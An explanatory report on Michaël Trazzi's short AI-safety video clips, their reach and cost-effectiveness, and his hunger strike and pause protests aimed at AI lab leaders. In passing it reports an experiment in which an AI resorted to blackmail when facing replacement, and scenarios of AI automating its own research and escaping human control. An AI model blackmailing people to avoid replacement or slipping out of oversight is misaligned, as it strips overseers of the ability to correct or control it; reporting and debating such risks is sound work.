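# Michaël Trazzi's short video clips and social media commentary on AI lab leaders

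## What does Trazzi post, and how does he make it?

Michaël Trazzi is a French podcaster, documentary maker and protest organiser who cuts short clips from interviews about artificial intelligence and posts them on TikTok, YouTube and X, mostly to warn people about advanced AI. Some of the speakers are lab leaders, meaning heads or founders of the companies that build the most advanced systems, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, but more are researchers, former executives and critics.

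Trazzi was 29 in September 2025, when he told his story to Business Insider in an essay that the blog technewsforg33ks reposted as *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025). He studied computer science and AI in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. He then worked as a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, and The San Francisco Standard (2025) also introduced him as a former AI researcher. He gradually moved into media with a YouTube channel, an AI safety interview podcast called The Inside View, and then a documentary about SB-1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. He learned some of the craft he now uses while making the film. On the crowdfunding website Manifund, he wrote that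 he had spent about six months on it, working with and learning from roughly four experienced video editors.

### The vocabulary of the clips

Viewers of these clips will probably hear the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though speakers define it differently. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, which is AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Trazzi defines it as AI that can perform any economically valuable task a human can. His definition covers every such task rather than most of them, but it doesn't require AI to do them better than humans. Two people can disagree about whether AGI is near simply because they use different definitions.

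A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or some other milestone will arrive. Here too, the speakers are often forecasting different events. Fortune (2026) reported that at the Davos meeting in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. Trazzi thinks AI will more likely than not be able to automate its own research and development before 2030. He fears this milestone most because a system that builds its own successors could slip out of human control.

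A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. When Trazzi spoke to Business Insider, he had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in mind. A year later, the term included systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Trazzi posts short-form video, the brief, usually vertical clips that platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts serve in an algorithmic feed. Viewers don't have to search for a clip or follow the account that posted it. The platform uses reactions such as watching or swiping past to decide how many more people will see the clip, so an account with few followers can reach a large audience. By early August 2025, Trazzi had about 2,000 followers, and one of his clips had passed half a million views.

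### From his own footage to other people's

Between June 2022 and July 2025, Trazzi filmed and edited about 20 short videos of his own on subjects such as AI policy and protests, as he explained in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and AI risk is one of its main causes.) When he tried to publish one TikTok a day, he ran out of footage and filled the gap with clips from interviews that other people had recorded. These reached far more viewers than his own videos had, so he switched to posting clips.

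Trazzi's work changed from deciding what to ask and shoot as a filmmaker to choosing what to keep from interviews. In August 2025, he told prospective donors on Manifund that he spent five to six hours a day going through podcasts for the best passages, most of which he never posted, and another two to three hours editing and uploading. The steps he listed were refitting a horizontal picture to a vertical screen by changing its scale, position or background; trying different captions; fixing the sound and subtitles; upscaling the image; uploading to each platform; and checking the result on different devices.

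From this he gets three to five finished cuts and posts the best. He aims for one to three posts a day because, he says, TikTok's algorithm works best for accounts that post no more than that. His figures add up to a working day of seven to nine hours, or from just over two hours to nine hours for each clip he posts.

Trazzi also tries to post soon after an interview appears online, because he expects the algorithm to promote new material. This makes him dependent on what other people say in a given week, and he listed a run of dull interviews among the most likely reasons the project might fall short. He was not very worried, because he expected people to talk about AI more as 2025 went on and good weeks to make up for bad ones.

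Trazzi deliberately does not end his clips with a call to action, such as a request to email a representative or visit a site. In his experience, a call to action makes a TikTok reach fewer people, mainly because viewers leave at that point when they might otherwise have let the video replay.

Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, doubted that the work amounts to a full-time job and thought that the average effective altruist with an interest in the subject could do it. Trazzi answered that it requires knowledge of AI and skill in short-form editing, and that few people have both. He had tried to teach AI to freelance editors with ten or twenty years' experience, and short-form editing to people who knew AI, and he thought that either group would need at least a month of mentoring. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI, agreed with Trazzi. Spartz had talked to perhaps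 100 people in the movement who work in media or want to, and he ranked Trazzi among the five most knowledgeable.

The hours are Trazzi's own estimate, which he gave while asking for money. Still, the editing tasks he lists are specific and believable, and finding two good minutes in a three-hour podcast could plausibly take as long as he says. Abramovitch may be at least partly right about skill. If a month or so of mentoring is enough, the barrier is real but not very high. As Trazzi himself pointed out, a newcomer could not build an audience that quickly.

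Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund who gave the project a small sum, asked how much a person can shape the narrative by curating rather than creating. Trazzi conceded that anyone who wanted to shape it profoundly would have to produce original material. He sees his clips as amplification. The people who give interviews have done the original work, but they lack the time, interest or skill to look for all the claims that someone could extract from it. He takes the raw interview, finds the message he thinks will matter to a particular audience, and packages it for a particular algorithm.

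That description understates how much discretion Trazzi has. He chooses the interview, the passage, where the clip starts and stops, and the caption.

### Three kinds of clip

When donors asked what messages he meant to spread, Trazzi sorted his output by how directly it deals with AI safety. His examples all come from the summer of 2025.

Clips entirely about safety are at the top. In one, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who now campaigns on the harms of technology, describes experiments in which Anthropic's AI resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement in an invented scenario. Trazzi valued the clip as a summary of recent research that most people could follow. In another, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, talks about fast takeoff, the idea that progress could speed up abruptly once AI does the work of AI researchers. This TikTok also introduces automated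 research and the governance questions it raises.

The clips in the middle group deal with safety partly or indirectly. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, talks about AI doing all human jobs, the need for superintelligence to be honest, and AI as the biggest issue of our time. Altman talks about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Trazzi expects clips like these to make viewers more receptive to a safety message later.

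The last kind is what he calls "AI is a big deal" content. His example is another clip of Altman, explaining that a user's ChatGPT logs might not stay private in a lawsuit, a subject unrelated to losing control of AI. He uses such clips to show that AI is becoming a major issue for society and to bring in people who would not have stopped to watch Kokotajlo.

Trazzi gives priority to fully safety-focused material if it could reach many people, then to the indirect kind, and occasionally posts something general. Because reach matters, he may pass over a sound but dull passage about safety for a livelier one about jobs. Nathan Metzger, another commenter on the proposal, noticed that some of the most-watched clips hardly touched on AI safety. The privacy clip had drawn more views than any of the others Trazzi named.

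The clips he picked out in his progress reports over the following weeks tend to be alarming. In one from August 2025, Harris called the process of building ever more powerful systems "insane". In another, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, said that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI. In a third, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, described what he expected within one or two years, including AI that improves itself. The titles in the September report included one about workers who cannot retrain when AI takes all the jobs, and another about civilisation ending when machines do all the work.

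Few current lab leaders appear in these lists. Of the five clips Trazzi used to explain his three categories, two show Altman and one shows Sutskever, who counts as a lab leader although his company is far smaller than OpenAI. None of these three clips is in the category wholly about safety. The three August highlights feature a campaigner, a former executive and a critic. The speaker isn't named in one September title, about AI writing essentially all of the code within 12 months, but it closely resembles the forecast Amodei made at Davos a few months later. Trazzi chose these clips for donors, and his full output may have a different mix.

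Lab leaders are still especially useful to Trazzi. Futurism quoted him telling reporters in March 2026 that the labs' own chief executives, and not only he and other researchers, say the risk of human extinction is real. Viewers find that warning harder to dismiss from someone who sells the product than from Yudkowsky, who is expected to give it.

### What he does on X

The August 2025 proposal covers TikTok and YouTube but not X. On X, Trazzi posts clips, commentary and pictures from protests, and journalists reuse the pictures. In early March 2026, about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to object to its new contract with the Pentagon. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* carried two photographs credited to Trazzi's X account, one of them at the top of the article. Later that month, Futurism quoted a social media post, without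 naming the platform, in which he called a march on three AI companies "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". He also uses X for material that his videos leave out. On 8 January 2026, in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, he announced a 22-minute film about his hunger strike and sent readers to an X thread for the events it didn't include.

Neither this coverage nor his forum posts reproduce any of his X clips of lab leaders with the date and caption. There is therefore no reliable record outside X of how he introduces Altman or Amodei, or how often he adds his own interpretation above the video.

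In September 2025, Trazzi publicly asked Hassabis to state that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. In the Business Insider essay, he asked for a commitment not to release another frontier model on the same condition. The requests differ because a company can keep developing a model without releasing it. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he said "I think so", as Transformer reported in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. This fell short of what Trazzi had asked for, because Hassabis did not commit DeepMind to anything and the condition now included every country.

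*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) collects three posts from the Effective Altruism Forum about this gap between what a chief executive says and what he commits to. On 19 March 2026, Trazzi wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. He noted that Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models. By 7 July he was asking for a commitment rather than a statement, and had named China in the condition. He also directed readers to a page where he explains that a chief executive who "expects" something has not committed to it. On 15 September he credited Amodei and Altman with calling, over the previous week, for government intervention to pace frontier development, and criticized the US government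 for not answering them.

Trazzi also considers the constraints a leader faces. In an undated comment on the same forum, he asked whether investors would fire Amodei and install someone who would maximise profits. As he understood it, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the company's five board seats as of November 2024, so investors could not remove Amodei on their own, although a large enough majority of voting shareholders might first amend the trust and then replace the board.

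## How many people do the clips reach, and what is a view worth?

In the four weeks before Trazzi asked for money, from 14 July to 10 August 2025, his clips drew 1.3 million views on TikTok and YouTube together, a million of them in the last two weeks. His Manifund proposal projected that over the 20 weeks left in the year he would get 6.5 million views at the four-week average of 325,000 a week, or 10 million at the more recent pace of 500,000 a week. He called the project "Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel To Reach Ten Million People", but the projections are for views, so someone who watches five clips is counted five times.

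He then posted two updates. In the first, for 10 to 23 August, he reported 2.6 million views and a rise from 2,000 to about 14,400 followers. In the second, for 24 August to 7 September, he reported 2.4 million views, half from each platform, and 18,000 TikTok followers, more than his goal of 15,000.

Trazzi's first figure, "We've reached 2.6M views", probably covers only the first fortnight, which makes 5 million views in four weeks. It could also be a running total that includes the 1.3 million views from before the proposal. But that would leave 1.3 million for everything he posted that fortnight, and the three clips he highlighted had about 1.38 million between them. He described both fortnights as on track for 500,000 views a week, even though on this reading he was getting more than twice that.

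If so, he needed only 1.5 million more views in the remaining sixteen weeks to reach his lower target, and he probably got them. But he doesn't seem to have posted a final count. In late November 2026, his Manifund profile had no update on the TikTok project after September 2025 and no figures for 2026, though it had final reports on several of his other projects.

A few clips account for much of the total. The clip of Eric Schmidt had 1.2 million views by late August, nearly half of that fortnight's count. Among the five clips Trazzi used to explain what he posts, one of Altman on the privacy of ChatGPT logs had 600,000 views and another of him on sycophancy had 400,000. The clip of Harris on the blackmail experiments had 176,000, the one of Sutskever had 156,000, and the one of Kokotajlo on fast takeoff had 55,000. Altman's two clips drew 72% of the five clips' views. His privacy clip,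 which had the least to do with safety, drew eleven times as many views as Kokotajlo's.

The pattern has exceptions. Harris's clip was wholly about safety and got more views than Sutskever's, and the Schmidt clip is partly about AI that improves itself. Among the September clips, the one about workers who cannot retrain got 300,000 views, the most of the group, and the one about civilisation ending got 13,000, the fewest. Famous speakers and everyday subjects both seem to help, but a dozen or so clips are too few to tell which matters more.

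### Who is watching

Trazzi's first argument for TikTok was that most outreach on AI safety went to people who watch long YouTube videos and missed younger people who get their information from TikTok. As an example of the talent he hoped to reach, he named Alice Blair, who had left MIT to work at the Center for AI Safety, but Blair replied that she had never used TikTok.

His own data don't support the argument either. In September 2025 he published audience figures in the comments under Abramovitch and Chen (2025), *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, an attempt to compare what donors get from different video makers. His TikTok audience was 88% over 25 and 61% over 35. A third of it was in the United States, and more than half in high-income countries.

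This audience is a poor match for a plan to recruit students but a better one for a plan to make voters aware of AI. Trazzi soon used the same figures to argue that it was worth more than his critics thought.

By early August, about 50,000 people, or 3 to 4% of viewers, had liked, shared, commented or followed, and about 0.5% had clicked through to Trazzi's profile.

### Two thousand dollars a week

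Trazzi asked for $40,000 for the 20 weeks, or $2,000 a week, and said he would work fewer weeks if he raised less. He justified this rate, about $100,000 a year, as roughly what he was giving up by not returning to machine-learning engineering in France. He later lowered the goal to $29,700 because he expected funding from outside Manifund to take over.

He also compared his cost per thousand views with that of TikTok ads. In his best case, donors would pay $4, compared with $5 to $15 for the ads, whose viewers he expected to be much less engaged. At his base rate of 325,000 views a week, donors would pay about $6, which is within the range for ads. If his two updates mean what they appear to mean, the actual cost in those four weeks was about $1.60.

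Abramovitch wrote that paying $100,000 a year to repost short clips showed spending in effective altruism had "gotten a bit out of control". He was confident that students, or effective altruists in poorer countries, could have four to five times the impact for the same money. He also rejected the engineer's salary as a benchmark, because he didn't think people doing non-profit work should expect to earn as much as they possibly could. Another commenter, Cian, put the price at $100 to $300 a clip, which is about what $100,000 a year comes to at one to three clips a day. Cian hoped someone would make the clips as a hobby if Trazzi stopped.

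Trazzi gave up the comparison with engineering. He said instead that AI safety non-profits already paid him this rate for video work, and that he charged companies at least 30% more. He had paid himself for only two of the eight or nine months he spent making his SB-1047 documentary, and had concluded that he could not work productively for long that way. A cheaper replacement would start without an audience, so donors would have to pay for a couple of months of growth that might never happen. He accepted that an unsuccessful clip looks expensive on its own, but most of the value comes from the few that succeed.

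Drew Spartz made a similar argument about quality. He wrote that views follow a power law, so a video 10% better than its competitors might get ten times as many views. If that is right, a slightly worse editor is poor value even at a fifth of the price. Spartz also thought the project could reach 10 million views a month within a few months. Views in the September fortnight were running at about half that rate.

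Trazzi's own growth is some evidence against his claim about newcomers. Abramovitch dated Trazzi's first TikTok to 15 June 2025, and within two months the clips were drawing half a million views a week. Someone who already knew the subject might not need a long or expensive trial. But Abramovitch didn't point to anyone getting similar results for a fifth of the money.

Donors had different views. Chen suspected that effective altruism should pay people a lot more, and was sympathetic to seeing the grant as late payment for the documentary. AI safety researcher Neel Nanda wasn't confident the project was a good idea, but he thought it was plausible and worth learning more about, so he funded another month.

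### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

A month later, Abramovitch and Chen tried to answer the question quantitatively. Both had some stake in it, since Abramovitch had just argued against this grant and Chen had given to it. When they published the analysis in Manifund's newsletter, Chen said he wanted better estimates of the impact of the work Manifund funds.

Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. They multiply it by three scores to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM), and then divide by cost:

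QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is audience quality. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and people score higher if they have more influence or money, or have yet to choose a career. Abramovitch expected most audiences to fall between 1 and 10.

Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers how important the message is and how well it gets across. It is scored relative to an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety. If you value ten minutes of another video as much as one minute of Miles's, that video scores 0.1.

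Qm measures how closely the message matches the scorer's values. It runs from 1, for the message the scorer would most like viewers to hear, to −1 for its opposite.

Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar. They listed Trazzi's TikTok at 18 QAVM per dollar and gave it an overall quality score of 0.1. For comparison, paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8.

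Trazzi replied that the true figure was 389. He had two complaints, one about the cost and one about the minutes.

Abramovitch first put the cost at $24,000. Trazzi said it should be $8,000, for the four weeks he had worked on the grant. Abramovitch then raised his figure to $26,000, counting all 13 weeks since the first TikTok at $2,000 each. He counted unpaid time for every creator, because otherwise anyone could look cost-effective for a while by not paying themselves. This method seems fairer, and Trazzi accepted the $26,000.

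Trazzi had the better case on minutes watched. Abramovitch had asked him for viewer-minutes in a private message but received only view counts, so Abramovitch estimated the minutes by multiplying views by an average clip length and an assumed share watched. Trazzi later explained that TikTok has no easy way to export watch time and that he had been away from his laptop. When he added up the watch time by hand, he got 4.15 million minutes between 15 June and 10 September. Dividing that by $26,000 gives about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

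Trazzi first described the listed 18 as quality-adjusted and later as plain viewer-minutes. The later description is almost certainly correct. Michael Dickens, another commenter, recalculated the rankings from the same data, and his scores imply that Trazzi's TikTok had a little over half as many viewer-minutes per dollar as Miles's channel. Abramovitch had credited Miles with 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar, which puts Trazzi at roughly 17 before any adjustment for quality. The possible results are therefore:

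| Basis | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Quality score | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's original estimate | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Trazzi's minutes, Abramovitch's score | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Trazzi's minutes, Trazzi's score | 160 | 1 | 160 |

The clips do somewhat better than paying strangers to watch if the figure is 16, and match the lower end of the good channels if it is 160. They look respectable before any adjustment for quality, because Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an announcement from a San Francisco co-working space, puts AI safety video as a whole at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. The 160 may be too low, because it counts only TikTok minutes and the same weeks of work also produced YouTube views.

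The clips cost much less per minute watched than Trazzi's films. His SB-1047 documentary cost $157,000 and got 2,500 hours of watch time on YouTube, or about one minute per dollar, not counting views on X. His later film about the hunger strike got 2,600 hours for about $13,500 in contractors' fees, or nearly 12 minutes per dollar, not counting any pay for Trazzi.

Like Trazzi, Miles had corrections. He thought the analysis had overstated his funding and left out his most-watched videos, and so understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of more than 12. With errors this large at both ends, the original ranking isn't very reliable.

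### How closely do people watch?

The remaining gap is tenfold, between Abramovitch's quality score of 0.1 and Trazzi's score of 1. Trazzi rated his audience 3, up from Abramovitch's 2, because most of his viewers were over 35 and many lived in rich countries. He rated alignment 0.75, since he doesn't fully agree with every clip he posts, while Abramovitch's rating, inferred from the total, was near 0.5. Together, these two differences make Trazzi's quality score a little over twice as high. The rest of the gap comes from fidelity, which Abramovitch rated 0.1 and Trazzi rated 0.45.

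Abramovitch's reason was that clips of other people's podcasts don't do a great job of getting a message across. Trazzi replied that the clips with most of the watch time run for two to four minutes and make their point more crisply than an average minute of podcast. He had scored each of his ten best-performing TikToks for fidelity and weighted the scores by minutes watched, and his first result was 0.9.

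Nanda struggled to imagine that for anything on TikTok. He pictured most viewers scrolling idly, watching a clip for a bit and then moving on. He thought even those who stopped would take time to get out of scrolling mode and so miss large parts of the video. He had already said that an overall score of 0.1 might be reasonable for TikTok, although he thought Abramovitch had been unfair to Trazzi's long YouTube interviews.

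Trazzi conceded that 0.9 was far too high and halved it, so that his best clips would score no higher than an average episode of a serious AI podcast. But he argued that his viewers were attentive, citing the Schmidt clip, which had 1.4 million views by then. TikTok's figures showed that 15.5% of viewers, or about 217,000 people, watched all of it. About 11,000 people had followed him. If all of them had finished the clip, then 5% of those who finished it wanted to see more.

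These are decent numbers for a long clip in a feed, but they also support Nanda's point. TikTok's retention figures for the same clip show that 18% of viewers were still watching at the halfway point and 10% at the end. (Trazzi didn't explain why 15.5% finished the clip if only 10% were still there at the end.) The people who stay do seem to pay attention, and they contribute a large share of the minutes watched. A score of 0.45 still looks generous, since it rates a typical minute of these clips almost as highly as a minute of a podcast that someone chose to play. Trazzi also scored the clips himself, and he included only the ten that had done best.

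### The first minute and the hundredth

Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes watched. He argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first, so counting minutes overrates long videos relative to short ones. Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217 views per dollar, followed by 80,000 Hours' AI in Context with 36.

Dickens didn't think views alone were the right measure either. When he combined the two measures with a geometric mean, which stops one extreme value from dominating, Trazzi fell to fifth. But that calculation used the mistaken figure of 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Using 160 would nearly triple Trazzi's combined score, putting him first on that ranking too.

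Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long deep dive. He pointed out that the finding against short videos followed fairly directly from the choice of metric. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice between videos, but said he would choose the hour-long one if 5 or 6 million people watched it. He thought value rose almost in proportion to minutes, and asked when a video of a minute or less had ever led anyone to act.

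Matt Brooks replied that almost nobody acts on any single video, long or short. He thought a short clip was valuable because it steers a person's feed towards similar videos, and because it may be the only thing about AI safety that person sees. His view is close to Trazzi's theory of repeated exposure.

Spartz, who had defended Trazzi's skill and pay, was more sceptical about the format. He suggested measuring influence by advertising prices, and estimated that a short-form view earns 10 to 100 times less than a long-form one. He had decided against making short videos because their creators famously struggle to get an audience to buy a product, let alone join a protest.

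Part of that discount must reflect length, since people usually watch more minutes per view of a long video. Spartz's earnings also give Dickens some support. His 40-minute video made about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. But advertisers pay for sales, and a viewer who would never buy anything from a TikTok might still remember a warning from it.

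The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns mainly through traditional media, tests its effect more directly by surveying people to see whether an article or video has changed their minds about AI as an existential risk. It reports a lasting change in 22% of them on average, and its founder thought the method would suit social media. Surveying people who had watched the Schmidt or Altman clips would give better evidence of what a view is worth than another round of quality scores.

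## How do the clips serve his campaigning?

Trazzi expects little from any single viewing of a clip. His theory, which he calls progressive exposure, is that people take up the arguments about AI risk only after encountering them several times from different sources. In an August 2025 forum post, he wrote that most people who ended up working in AI safety had needed several such encounters before they acted. He thought it takes more than one encounter just to understand the basic arguments fully.

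His example was his own experience with AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others about how AI could automate AI research and escape human control. He first heard the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, which gave him a rough idea of it. Then he read the full text while listening to the audio version, and picked up many more details. Spartz's animated video made him feel the scenario, and a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, made it more concrete with a board game. Finally, cutting clips from Kokotajlo's interviews made him remember the main points.

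This is believable, but Trazzi already worked in the field and sought out most of this material. None of the five steps was watching a short clip. The example supports the idea that repetition helps a motivated person, but it is little evidence of how repetition affects a stranger who happens to see a clip of Kokotajlo while scrolling.

Trazzi relies on TikTok's algorithm to motivate strangers who see a clip. He expects it to show similar videos to anyone who reacts, and he expects the most curious viewers to find courses, fellowships and jobs on their own. He doesn't seem to have published figures on how many do.

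Alice Blair, whom Trazzi had named as the kind of recruit he wanted, doubted that such people were on TikTok. She had never used it, and had been reading LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length, well before she heard of TikTok. She suspected that many of the most self-directed people deliberately avoid such apps. Trazzi agreed that the people he most wanted would favour less noisy platforms. But he thought other campaigners were neglecting short-form video, and that someone who avoids TikTok might still hear about a clip from a friend. He also remembered Patel saying that short-form video brought 30% of his podcast's growth.

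That figure is second-hand, but it is the best evidence Trazzi offers that clips lead people to longer material. It may not apply to his own channel. Patel's clips advertise Patel's podcast, but Trazzi's come from many different shows, so his viewers have no single obvious place to go next.

Cameron Holmes, another commenter, liked the project but expected most of its impact to come from public awareness, and suggested that Trazzi emphasize that goal. He guessed that one extra person working full-time on AI safety might be worth about as much as 10,000 people informed enough to consider the issue when they vote. By that estimate, the Schmidt clip would be worth as much as one recruit if just under 1% of its 1.2 million views produced such a voter. Trazzi called awareness "a nice externality". Given how many of his viewers are over 35, awareness seems a more realistic goal than recruitment.

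### Asking viewers for nothing

Nathan Metzger also valued awareness, which he thought probably had to come before good AI policy. But he complained in the Manifund comments that none of the clips included a request for viewers to learn more, share the video or call their representatives.

Trazzi left calls to action out of his clips because he said they reduce reach, and he added that they are unusual on TikTok, especially in clips. He hoped the most interested viewers would visit his profile instead. By August 2025 he had received about 5,000 profile visits, which had led to 4,000 views of his three pinned videos. He concluded that a large fraction of visitors watched a pinned video, though the views could also have come from about 1,300 people watching all three. He was considering pinning a video with a strong call to action and planned to link to aisafety.com, a directory of resources,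 but he had no clickable link yet.

A month later, Trazzi provided the best argument for Metzger's side. On 30 May 2025, the little-known YouTube channel Siliconversations had released a video about how emailing a representative about AI takes only 17 seconds with a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with the animation channel Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views, but Trazzi gathered from people at both organisations that it had led to far fewer emails. He thought Siliconversations had succeeded because the entire point of its video was to ask viewers to send an email.

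The Siliconversations rate is at least 2.5%. Only about 0.5% of Trazzi's viewers clicked on his profile, so he would have fallen far short of that rate even if everyone who clicked had sent an email.

He drew a general lesson from this. Abramovitch had defended viewer-minutes partly on the ground that longer videos are likelier to make people act. If action is the goal, Trazzi replied, it would be better to measure it directly:

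Quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view

Abramovitch and Chen had used the same three quality scores. Trazzi's own clips would score close to zero by this formula. He thought the formula might be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. He preferred to compare videos with the same purpose: short clips introduce people to the subject, targeted videos like the one from Siliconversations get them to act, and technical podcasts inform people already in the field.

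This is a reasonable division of labour, but it makes progressive exposure hard to test. If a clip works as he hopes, the result appears months later on someone else's website, and the person may not remember the clip. Trazzi could get some evidence by occasionally posting a clip that asks viewers to do something. He posts one to three times a day, so he would lose little reach.

Surveys offer some evidence that media can change minds, but little of it concerns clips. The Existential Risk Observatory is a campaign group, and its figure of 22% measures its own effect. People taking a survey also probably pay more attention than people scrolling through a feed. If 22% of the 217,000 people who finished the Schmidt clip changed their minds, that would be about 48,000 people. This estimate is almost certainly too high, since Schmidt talked about much besides existential risk.

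Trazzi has run one small test of his own, polling 21 people in November 2024 before and after a screening of a rough cut of his SB-1047 documentary. He reported that their understanding of the positions on the bill rose by 1.4 points, but didn't give the scale. The audience had come to an AI conference and watched a film of more than an hour, so we can't infer much about TikTok from the result.

### Using the leaders' own words

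Trazzi also uses lab leaders' statements to justify demands on them. This takes much the same skill as clipping, because both require finding the most important passage in a long interview. His campaign has relied on this approach since early September 2025, when he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. His last progress report on the TikTok project covers the same fortnight.

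*Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces Trazzi's opening statement from X. Trazzi was outside DeepMind to support Guido Reichstadter, who was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic. He urged all of DeepMind's directors and staff to do everything they could to end the race to build more powerful AI. He wanted something much narrower from Hassabis, a public promise that DeepMind would pause if its rivals did. Trazzi later argued that this was a reasonable request "given all public statements he [Hassabis] made regarding AI Safety".

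Mikhail Samin, a sceptical commenter on LessWrong, thought the strikers were acting on feelings of powerlessness and had no real plan. In his view, a hunger strike works only if the target will either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and AI companies would not give in to a handful of outsiders. He also thought the promise the strikers demanded would reveal DeepMind's position without changing what it did, because the other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the US government told them to. He would have asked DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

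Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter's strike, not his own. He said he had not portrayed Hassabis as a villain, and he thought DeepMind could well agree to his request. He pointed to two articles in Business Insider, three press interviews in 24 hours, and encouragement in the street from employees of Google DeepMind and other technology companies.

Another commenter thought the demand was clever because DeepMind could accept it without giving anything up, and the campaign would get a major publicity win. Samin did not dispute that the promise was easy to make. They disagreed about whether a public statement is worth having when its condition will probably never be met. It might be, if it makes the next company's refusal harder to explain or gives a government something to build on. But Samin was right that the statement would achieve nothing unless a government acted,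 and Trazzi has since moved towards his position.

A series of marches in San Francisco followed, under the name Stop the AI Race. For the march on 21 March 2026, the organisers defined a conditional pause more strictly, as a lab's commitment to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did the same, with independent auditors checking compliance. On their event page, Stop The AI Race (2026) quoted Amodei wishing "we had 5 to 10 years" and describing an "incredible market race" between the companies. They argued that someone who would slow down if others did should be willing to commit to it publicly.

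*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people outside Anthropic, while Futurism put the number at nearly 200.

The organisers moved the second march from 27 June to 11 July. This time, Stop The AI Race also cited OpenAI's charter, which they said committed the company to stop competing if another lab was closer to AGI. Four days before the march, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. The writer Robin Sloan joined them and estimated the crowd "in the low hundreds" (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). He came because of the demand, and said he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. He was impressed that a protest movement had an objective companies could conceivably meet.

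Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticised the protesters' demands as "hedged", and the AI safety community for sounding the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. Trazzi seems to have accepted the criticism, because he recommended the article to people considering the July march. He also quoted Scott Alexander's remark that about half the participants would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". That month he said his aim had widened from persuading chief executives to making AI a more prominent political issue.

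By the third march, on 17 September, Trazzi was asking San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters outside the technology conference. They may not have been the whole march, which was planned to go from OpenAI to City Hall. Trazzi had also called the protest at a few days' notice, for a Thursday morning, so the low turnout isn't good evidence that support had fallen.

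### What the leaders said next

Trazzi claims one success, Hassabis's remark at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone joined in. Hassabis said this a couple of weeks after Trazzi released his film about the hunger strike, and Trazzi called it the film's main impact in his final report to donors. Friends at DeepMind had sent him many comments about the film, and he wrote that he assumed people inside the company had watched it and that this had either put pressure on Hassabis or led the interviewer to ask the question. By March, the organisers were telling potential marchers that "Public pressure works."

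The timing fits, and the question was very close to the one Trazzi had been asking since September. The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News had covered the strike, so an interviewer could easily have known about it. But Trazzi had no direct evidence for either explanation, and an interviewer at Davos might also have asked about a pause without having heard of him.

The case for Trazzi's influence on later events is weaker. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown between labs if it found major risks. He modelled it on FINRA, a financial regulator, and wanted it to start with voluntary tests that would later become mandatory, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*.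 The proposal goes further than his answer at Davos because it includes a mechanism, but it still doesn't commit DeepMind to stop if the other labs do.

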